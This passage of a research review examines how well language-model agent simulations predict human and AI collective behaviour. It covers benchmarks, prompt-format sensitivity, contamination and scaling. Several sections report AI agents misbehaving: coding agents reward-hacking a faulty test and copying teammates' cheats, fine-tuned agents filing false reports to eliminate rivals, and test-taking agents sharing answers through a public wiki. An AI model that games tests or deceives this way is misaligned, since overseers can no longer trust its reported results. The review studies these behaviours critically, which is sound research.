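Anthis and colleagues cite two other successes. One team interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a model, which predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. Another team fine-tuned a model on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models.

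No deep MARL model has a comparable record. But members of a society respond to one another repeatedly, while a survey respondent answers alone, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* notes that the interview-based agents did worse in economic games that involve such interaction. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies. They worry that models give answers that are too uniform or too geared to pleasing the user, misrepresent some groups, produce humanlike answers through unhumanlike processes, and fail in unfamiliar situations. In one game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one point less than the other player. People's choices vary widely around a median of 17, but models almost always chose 19 or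 20.

### How researchers have checked simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. They found that 22 relied mainly on what they call subjective checks, and 15 relied on nothing else. For some of these checks, people or another language model judged whether the agents seemed human, and this was a main check in 12 of the 35 studies. For others, the researchers pointed to a loose resemblance to a known pattern, such as echo chambers. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models.

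They still think that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Modellers have traditionally defended a simulation either by fitting it closely to data or by keeping it so simple, like Schelling's coins, that anyone can see why the pattern appears. A language model is hard to fit to a real population, and "calibration" usually means rewording the prompt until the agents sound right. It also has billions of parameters, so nobody can trace why a pattern appears. Models may exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group, and they become erratic in situations unlike their training data, which is where a government would most want a forecast.

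Cost discourages the checks that might help. Most of the studies in the review relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values of each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the second total as half a million, apparently by mistake.)

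### One persona in three formats

Even the layout of a prompt can be a hidden setting. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The team changed only the layout, using a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table.

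With the model gpt-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was a bulleted list than when it was prose. The gap due to format was about 77 percentage points in claude-haiku-4-5, 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and 1 in deepseek-v3.2. In another test, gpt-5.2 faced an opponent that always cooperated, so an agent could earn 3 points a round by cooperating or 5 by defecting. Agents given the table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents given the prose, the largest difference possible. The agents with the table must therefore have defected essentially every time and those with the prose cooperated essentially every time, although both had the same instructions.

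Other changes mattered much less. Changing how the history of play was presented usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points, though the team tried this only with the prose persona. Researchers can't tell in advance which details are harmless, and they learn little about one model by checking another.

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers should make claims no stronger than their robustness audits support. An exploratory result should at least hold when the prompt, seed and model change. A claim about why a group cooperates also needs checks on how the researcher specified the agents, their memory and the rules of interaction. Claims about interventions need the most extensive audit, and claims about "LLM agents" in general need several model families. Under the proposal, if a result depends on a meaningful feature of the society, such as who knows whom, the researcher should limit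 the claim to societies of that kind. A result that depends on an incidental detail, such as bullet points in the prompt, is probably an artefact.

### Human beginnings without human development

The 2026 benchmark, SILICA, compares agents directly with people, which a robustness audit doesn't do. It put 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through five standard experiments. For most measures, it tested whether the models came within a preset margin of the human figure.

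In the public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people's first-round contributions. None matched them in the tenth round, when people contribute only about 15% of their money, and seven contributed more than they had at the start. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, people in published studies cooperate in 20 to 50% of rounds, and all 12 models fell outside that range. Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. The models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the SILICA results may not hold for the strongest models.

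*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examined individual behaviour as well as averages by recreating a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The network was either a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each or an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In two further conditions, the neighbours changed every round. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of players' individual cooperation rates.

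| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar in the two fixed networks, as it was among people. The team chose this model from nine it tried on the grid because its overall cooperation was closest to people's, which makes the match weaker evidence. The similarity between networks is better evidence because the team did not use it to select the model.

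The agents differed from one another much less than people did, except in the uneven network, perhaps because players there had such different numbers of neighbours. The agents also followed different rules from people. The team estimated each player's probability of cooperating, given how many neighbours had just cooperated and what the player had just done. On the fixed grid, after a player had cooperated, the agents' probabilities differed from the human ones by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this error to 25 points and added a parameter that the researchers could adjust.

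### Why the individual rule matters

As with the two canal models, matching averages can hide different responses to an intervention, and feedback between neighbours can magnify the difference. Suppose that a player cooperates with probability $a+bx$, where $x$ is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. If everyone follows this rule, cooperation settles at the level where $x=a+bx$, so

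$$x=\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

People who respond weakly to their neighbours might have $a=0.32$ and $b=0.2$, and agents who respond strongly might have $a=0.08$ and $b=0.8$. Both groups settle at 40% cooperation. If a small reward for cooperating then raises $a$ by 0.05 in both groups, cooperation rises to 46% among the people and 65% among the agents, because the agents respond much more strongly to changes in their neighbours' behaviour.

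The match at 40% would also have supported a false claim about mechanism, that people cooperate mainly because their neighbours do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that their agents often responded to neighbours more strongly than people did, so a simulation like theirs could greatly exaggerate the effect of an intervention. They consider group-level agreement useful for forecasting under conditions close to the original experiment, but inadequate for explaining behaviour or designing interventions.

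### Do agents need something at stake?

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) offers a deeper reason for the mismatch. It starts from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. In Sutton's examples, such as chess, both kinds of method were applied to the same task. Language models, however, were trained to predict text, and researchers then used them to replace hand-built agents whose task was to act in a society.

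Cooperation is only a problem for those who could do better by defecting. A predictor of text gains and loses nothing from the interactions it predicts, so Downes and colleagues conclude that it can describe the problem but never faces it. They accept that language-model agents may be adequate for studying how conventions or opinions spread, but doubt that these agents can represent bargaining, punishment or the formation of norms.

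Their pilot used 540 agents from three model families, in groups of four. For eight periods, each agent requested between 0 and 36 units from a shared store. In one condition, the prompt described payoffs that had no lasting effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units. Every period, the program added the agent's request to its reserve and subtracted 20 units. An agent whose reserve reached zero was out for good. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to request 13.75 units on average, since $50+8\times13.75=8\times20$. In a third condition, the prompt told the story without saying what happened to the units.

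Afterwards, agents stated how much they would take for each possible level of requests by the others. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve said they would take 12.1 units less than those without one, and Nova agents said 8.8 less. Claude agents showed no clear difference. No agent in any condition was a free rider, meaning one that takes the maximum whatever others do. In a human study of a different game, about 30% of people were free riders.

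But the pilot posed no dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty, and the level of the store didn't affect anyone's payoff. The store was supposed to collapse if it was still empty after restocking, but restocking always added at least a tenth of the missing units, so an empty store with a capacity of 300 went back to 30. An agent that requested 36 units every period would have gained 16 a period without harming anyone.

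This is a failure of verification, because the program didn't implement the dilemma that the prompt described. Checking the program against the conditions for a social dilemma that Hughes and colleagues set in 2018 would have exposed the failure, because an agent's earnings didn't depend on what the others did. Running a few scripted agents, some greedy and some restrained, would have shown this before the experiment began.

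The absence of free riding is therefore weak evidence about stakes, since there was nothing to free-ride on. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, which Downes and colleagues take as a sign that they were following the story in the prompt instead of the real payoffs. But the agents couldn't read the code, so the story was nearly all they had, and people who had heard that a shared store might run out could also have held back. The condition with reserves also added a running balance and extra arithmetic, so the change in stated requests may only show that the models can work out a budget.

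Several other explanations could account for the lack of free riders:

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Predicting text gave the models no interests of their own | Train agents on the consequences of their actions in a real dilemma |
| All the agents are versions of one narrow persona | Give them varied backgrounds and preferences |
| Training as helpful assistants made them cooperative | Test the same models before that training |
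| The simulated world was inadequate | Put the same agents in a world with a real dilemma |

There is a little evidence on the third. Downes and colleagues cite a study in which one Llama model tended to cooperate more before assistant training than after it. On the second, SILICA found that a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models. Varied personas might therefore produce free riders even if the agents have nothing at stake. But the researcher would then be choosing the number of free riders, just as a MARL researcher chooses how much guilt to build into agents.

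A broader objection is that agents in a simulation only need to act as people with interests would, and don't need to have interests themselves. A good enough predictor should predict selfishness too. SILICA gives Downes and colleagues some support, because a simple Roth–Erev learner, which adjusts to its own payoffs, cooperated in 42% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, within the human range that every language model missed. But the same learner's contributions barely declined in the public goods game, so learning from payoffs wasn't enough to make it behave like people. Downes and colleagues agree that stakes alone would produce social behaviour but not necessarily human social behaviour.

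### Experiments the models have read

Language models have been trained on many of the papers that researchers use to test them. An agent that behaves like the participants in a famous experiment may be reproducing the published result, a problem known as contamination. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to avoid it by calling the two actions "green" and "brown". New labels may not be enough, and SILICA used a stronger test by changing the payoffs so that the published behaviour was no longer advantageous.

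In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the other refuses, both normally get nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points, so refusing any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one of the 12 models switched from refusing to accepting at the right point, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It had adopted the human threshold, which lost it points in this game. Other models showed no threshold at all, and memory of the experiment doesn't explain that either.

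The same model seemed to carry over a human pattern from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma to a version altered so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. It never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People defect at the end of the ordinary game because their partner can no longer retaliate, but defecting gained the model nothing in the altered version.

Contamination is harder to establish in the naming game, where agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a shared name. In 2025 Ashery and colleagues reported that populations of language models form such conventions by themselves. Barrie and Törnberg replied that nobody could distinguish this from models reproducing experiments described in their training data. In SILICA, every agent first saw the same list of names in the same order, and six models agreed almost instantly, which looked like memory.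 When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of those models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50. Part of the apparent convention had come from the shared order of the list, which a check for contamination alone would have missed.

### The two kinds of agent compared

| | Agents trained from nothing | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Rewards shape the policy, but a researcher chose them | The prompt states them, and the model may not act on them |
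| Prior knowledge | Only what the researcher builds in | Extensive, though learned from what people write |
| Diversity | Separate networks can develop differently | One model usually plays everybody |
| Contamination | Agents can't have read the experiment, but whoever chose the reward has | Agents may repeat published results |
| Reproducibility | Needs the code, settings and seeds | Also needs the exact model |

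Using one language model for every agent resembles parameter sharing in MARL. Each agent has its own persona and history in its prompt, but all of them process that information in the same way. MARL agents with separate networks can differ more, but those in Clean Up had nearly identical motives. So neither method yet represents the variety of people in a real village.

If a company withdraws a model that it offers only online, nobody can rerun simulations that used it, and its successor may be a poor substitute. In SILICA, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same laboratory, cooperated in all of them. Broad findings can survive, though. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the results of an earlier simulation of agents sharing a resource. Researchers who need the strongest online model could repeat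 their main result on an open-weight one, which others can keep and rerun.

### Correcting predictions with human data

A more cautious use of language models doesn't require them to replace people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated respondents unreliable as substitutes, and study ways to combine predictions with real measurements. In the simplest version, a model predicts the behaviour $\hat y$ of $N$ people, and researchers measure the real behaviour $y$ of a random sample of $n$ of them. The estimated average is

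$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right).$$

Suppose the model predicts an average of 20 hours of canal cleaning across 1,000 households. For the 100 households whose hours were recorded, it predicts an average of 21, but the real average was 15. The correction is therefore −6, which lowers the estimate for all 1,000 households from 20 hours to 14. If the model's errors vary widely between households, the estimate is still right on average, but it may be no more precise than one based on the 100 measurements alone.

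The correction is valid only for the conditions in which researchers took those measurements, so they would have to measure some households again if the village put up a public board of cleaning hours.

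## When do results carry over to future populations of AI agents?

Some claims drawn from simulated societies are about AI agents, not people. These agents might be the software that already sets petrol prices, or the thousands of language-model agents that a company may soon have working on shared code. One step of the inference is easier for such claims, because the simulated agent can be the same model as the deployed one. A researcher can also copy the agent a thousand times and change one line of its input, which is impossible with a person.

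The likeness is still incomplete. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that an agent consists of a model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and manages its memory. Two companies can put the same model in different harnesses, give it different goals and set it among agents that run on other models. The model can also change without notice. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked a language model whether to give money to a partner it knew nothing about. It chose to give in about 60% of replies at first and 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same.

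### What carries over when agents stop learning

Unlike an agent in MARL training, a language model has fixed weights while it acts, so it can adapt only through the text in its context, such as its notes or a report of its last score. Results that depend on the learning process therefore don't transfer directly. Silly rules helped Köster and colleagues' agents because the agents needed practice at punishing. Larger networks fought more in Gathering because aiming a beam is hard to learn. Two pricing algorithms could keep charging high prices because neither had tried undercutting the other. A model that already knows how to punish, or that a price cut attracts customers, doesn't need to learn it by trial and error.

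Other results depend only on payoffs. The inequalities that define a social dilemma hold no matter who plays the game. But they describe only what an agent could gain by defecting. A population will move toward defection only if the agents themselves, the company that trains the next version, or the users who choose between agents respond to those gains.

Users alone can be enough. Take a large group in which each agent either contributes 1 unit to a common fund or keeps it. The fund doubles and everyone gets an equal share. If a share $x$ of the agents contributes, a contributor earns $2x$, a free rider earns $2x+1$, and the average is $1+x$. Suppose that users then adopt each kind of agent in proportion to what it earned. The new share of contributors is

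$$x' = x\cdot\frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

Cooperation falls from 50% to 33%, then 17%, then 5%, even though no agent has learned anything. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar outcome, in which prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while those that evolved under selection between groups stayed cooperative.

The evidence that agents respond to payoffs on their own is mixed. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied one another more than any other kind of player did, but how much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with its payoff ($r=0.25$). For two algorithms designed to learn from payoffs, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.90.

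Incentives mattered more in Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026). Agents competed in three simulated worlds and could report rivals for breaking the rules, and any report removed the accused. Half of the agents ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these worlds. In the two worlds where agents competed for users, removing any rival helped, and the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports. In a fishery, where a rival that overfishes harms everyone, their reports were mostly accurate. We would expect this pattern from the incentives, even though the agents' weights never changed during play. But agents that were prompted to win aggressively, rather than fine-tuned, filed far more false reports in the fishery, so we can't predict what a population will do from incentives alone.

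### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) is the largest experimental study of how behaviour spreads among agents, with 17 preregistered experiments covering six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

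Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' latest code, which was usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

| Situation | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the file |
| The file adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without that line |
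| Same agent gets a new problem and an empty file | 70% | 32% if its first file was also empty |
| Fresh agent gets a new problem and the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% if the first agent's file was empty |
| Agent in a network has a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

An AI reviewer helped only partly. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated anyway.

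Vaid planted most of the cheats and usually changed one thing at a time, so there is little doubt that seeing a cheat made agents cheat. Vaid also set the predictions and analysis before each experiment.

The claim that cheating emerges spontaneously in teams is weaker. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, but their instructions included a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who got that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who didn't get it cheated in 4 of 68, so the cheating seems to have resulted from the sentence rather than from being in a team.

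The figure of 20,111 also overstates the evidence. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid counted each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds. Counting each agent only once in the two largest of these experiments would reduce the total to about 12,400.

The problem is greatest for the networks, each of which is closer to a single observation than to 256 independent ones. Each of the 12 networks had 256 agents, including one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, nobody cheated. The agent counts imply that four networks worked on this second problem, so the evidence of spread comes from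 eight networks that all worked on the same problem. The evidence that warnings reduce cheating comes from comparing four of those networks with the other four.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Vaid also discusses the possibility that agents copy the cheat because the file shows them a method that works. Both seem to matter, but the method may matter more, because 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat without the labels, compared with 81 of 84 with them. If so, deleting a rejected cheat from the file should prevent more copying than relabelling it. Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

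How far the result extends to other models is unclear. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two Claude results could differ because of the model version or the set-up. The experiments firmly support the claim that one visible cheat can spread through a team of agents that rarely cheat alone. They also give good reason to expect that a visible cheat would increase cheating in deployed teams that run on similar models and share graded code, but not to predict the size of the increase.

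### Larger populations

Vaid's networks are small compared with some populations of agents already online. Wu and Xiao propose a way to predict what happens to a social mechanism as a population grows, without running the large simulation. They write the mechanism's effect in a population of $N$ agents as

$$E(N)=\sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N)+\text{interactions},$$

where $q_j$ is how often information of type $j$ reaches a decision and $\Delta_j$ is how much it changes the decision when it does. The first can often be worked out from the program's code. The second has to be measured, one decision at a time.

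Gossip can lose its effect as a population grows. If a victim tells four randomly chosen agents about a cheat, everyone else in a group of five hears about it, but in a group of 5,000 fewer than one in a thousand do. In simulations with hand-written rules, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 0.75 to 0.013 as the population grew a hundredfold, and its effect almost disappeared. With a public record, the share stayed near 0.93 and the effect survived, though the agents' rules for responding were the same.

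The population size at which gossip fails should be proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts. Results from the first test did not fit this law, apparently because agents with limited memory lost old reports when new ones arrived. A revised test removed the memory limit and also measured the point of failure differently, and its results fitted the law almost exactly.

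The evidence from language models is thinner. Wu and Xiao ran a full society of them at only two sizes. With 8 agents, gossip led to ten sanctions, and with 64 it didn't reach any of 945 decisions. The population size stated in a prompt had no detectable effect when the prompt gave only the number of agents who had complained about a partner, but it did when the prompt added a percentage. Their prediction that one model would ignore population size failed every criterion they had set. On another team's model, they predicted the right kind of collapse but put it at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. They logged their predictions before running the tests, but only internally. Their method therefore seems useful for predicting whether a mechanism will stop reaching decisions as the population grows, but much less useful for predicting at what population size.

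Increasing the number of agents can also change which outcome a population settles on. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues' *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents played the naming game with only two words, and the whole population usually settled on one. In small groups, the result was largely due to chance. If agents choose at random, the share choosing a given word typically varies by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10 and by 1.6 points in a group of 1,000, so a slight shared tendency that is lost in random variation in the smaller group can determine the result in the larger one. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, the population always settled on the same word. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents favoured one, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

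A test with a handful of agents can therefore be wrong even about direction. But large populations may be easier to predict than small ones if they resemble those in this study, where every agent ran on the same model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a more gradual pattern. As populations grew from 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken.

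### Newer models

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put their own gain first. They had six models write strategies for three social dilemmas, under instructions to be either "collective" or "exploitative", and turned each strategy into a program. This made groups of up to 256 agents practical, because the programs could play without calling a model.

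The three newer models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The older ones were DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b. These groups also differ in size, developer and reasoning ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of age. Another possible explanation is that the newer models are better at following instructions. Mistral's "exploitative" strategies were almost the same as its "collective" ones, so its groups may have avoided the worst outcomes because it failed to produce the exploitative strategies requested. If so, the outcome with newer models depends on what users ask for.

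The team then simulated users who switch to whichever model and instruction earns more. An exploitative strategy won in most settings, and it was usually Claude's. Group size mattered a lot. In a shared-resource game, groups of 4 reached 73% of the possible welfare gain, while groups of 64 reached 5%.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Willis and colleagues with four newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Strategies played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and the more successful ones spread through a population of 12. When the population started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The most direct comparison of generations was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet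 4.6, which gave nearly identical results with the basic prompt, with aggressive agents taking over in 4% and 2% of runs respectively. Across the whole study, a model's developer affected the results more than its generation did.

Both results may be right about their own games. In a pair, an agent can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a group, withholding a contribution punishes everyone. Contributors also get less back as groups grow. In the common-fund game, each unit contributed returns half a unit to the giver in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the results disagree. Running the same models in both games would help settle the question.

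For a claim about future models, each model is one observation, much as each trained population is for a claim about seeds. Five of Vaid's six commercial models copied cheats. The six aren't a random sample of models, since the five that copied all come from OpenAI, but even if they were, the true share of models that copy cheats could be as low as 42%. Future models may also differ from all six. A better approach is to repeat one fixed test on each new version. The direction of an effect may last longer than its size. Wu and Xiao found that a bad report about a partner kept reducing giving across model versions, even as the basic rate of giving changed.

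### What deployed agents have done

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit but meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 agents over eight months. As on human forums, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded roughly in inverse proportion to its age. But a discussion with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

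People steered the agents to some extent, but it is hard to determine how much. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate human influence, because the agents' software runs them on a regular schedule. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous because they posted regularly and 54.8% as human-influenced because they posted irregularly. The rest were unclear. None of six widely publicised episodes, which included a new religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

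These percentages are rough because an agent might check the forum on schedule but post only in response to some of what it reads. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular agents returned first, which shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners wrote or ordered the posts. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was far too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. The forum-wide patterns are therefore safer evidence about agents than any single famous post.

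Researchers also disagree about whether the activity was social. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the interaction was largely a thin imitation of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange.

Earlier simulations had anticipated some of this. De Marzo and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models formed networks dominated by a few highly connected members, and other studies in which agents followed majorities. But they noted the agreement afterwards and did not test a forecast made for such a platform. Unequal attention is also an easy pattern to match, since human forums have it too. De Marzo and colleagues cite no simulation that predicted the shortfall in upvotes, which they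 still can't explain. The number of comments per post followed a simple power law at first, but not over the full eight months, so a forecast of that pattern would have been correct in February but wrong by October.

A second case involved less human direction. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test at OpenAI found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers with one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the complete record of their edits. Agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in what they could see. For example, a page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the choices. A page's past popularity mattered little once it had dropped off the list, yet activity still became concentrated on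 a few pages.

This supports the laboratory finding that agents copy what is in view. It also shows the problem of equifinality, where different causes can produce the same pattern. Here a list of recent edits was enough to produce the kind of concentration that is often taken as a sign that agents prefer whatever is popular. The researchers built their copying models after the event and took the parameters from the same data. The models explain the wiki well but haven't yet predicted the behaviour of another population.

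### What a forecast should state in advance

A useful forecast about an AI population has to be specific enough to fail. Here is an invented one, based on Vaid's experiments, for a company whose coding agents share a repository:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | 60% gpt-5.6-luna and 40% Claude Opus 5.5, with exact versions, prompts and tools |
| Scale | 1,000 agents, each shown the 20 most recent submissions |
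| Incentives | Automatic tests decide what is accepted, and agents see the results |
| Human steering | People assign the tasks but don't review the code |
| Prediction | Luna agents shown an accepted cheat will cheat at least 20 percentage points more often than luna agents shown only honest code |
| Refutation | The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below 20 points |

The company could test this in a copy of the repository where the code can do no harm, by randomly choosing which teams of agents see a planted cheat. It should randomize by team because agents in the same team would pass the cheat on to each other.

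Averaging the results for each model may overestimate the effect in a mixed population. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat raised cheating by 52 points in luna, 41 in terra and 0 in Claude Opus 5.5, an average of 31 points. The increase in a population with equal numbers of each could be lower, because agents that never cheat also don't pass cheats on, and some may warn the others. Measuring it requires a trial with a mixed population.

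The forecast should also include an expiry date. Willis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in a February 2026 paper, and by November Vaid was testing Claude Opus 5.5. When the company replaces a model, it should repeat the test on the new one before relying on the old result.
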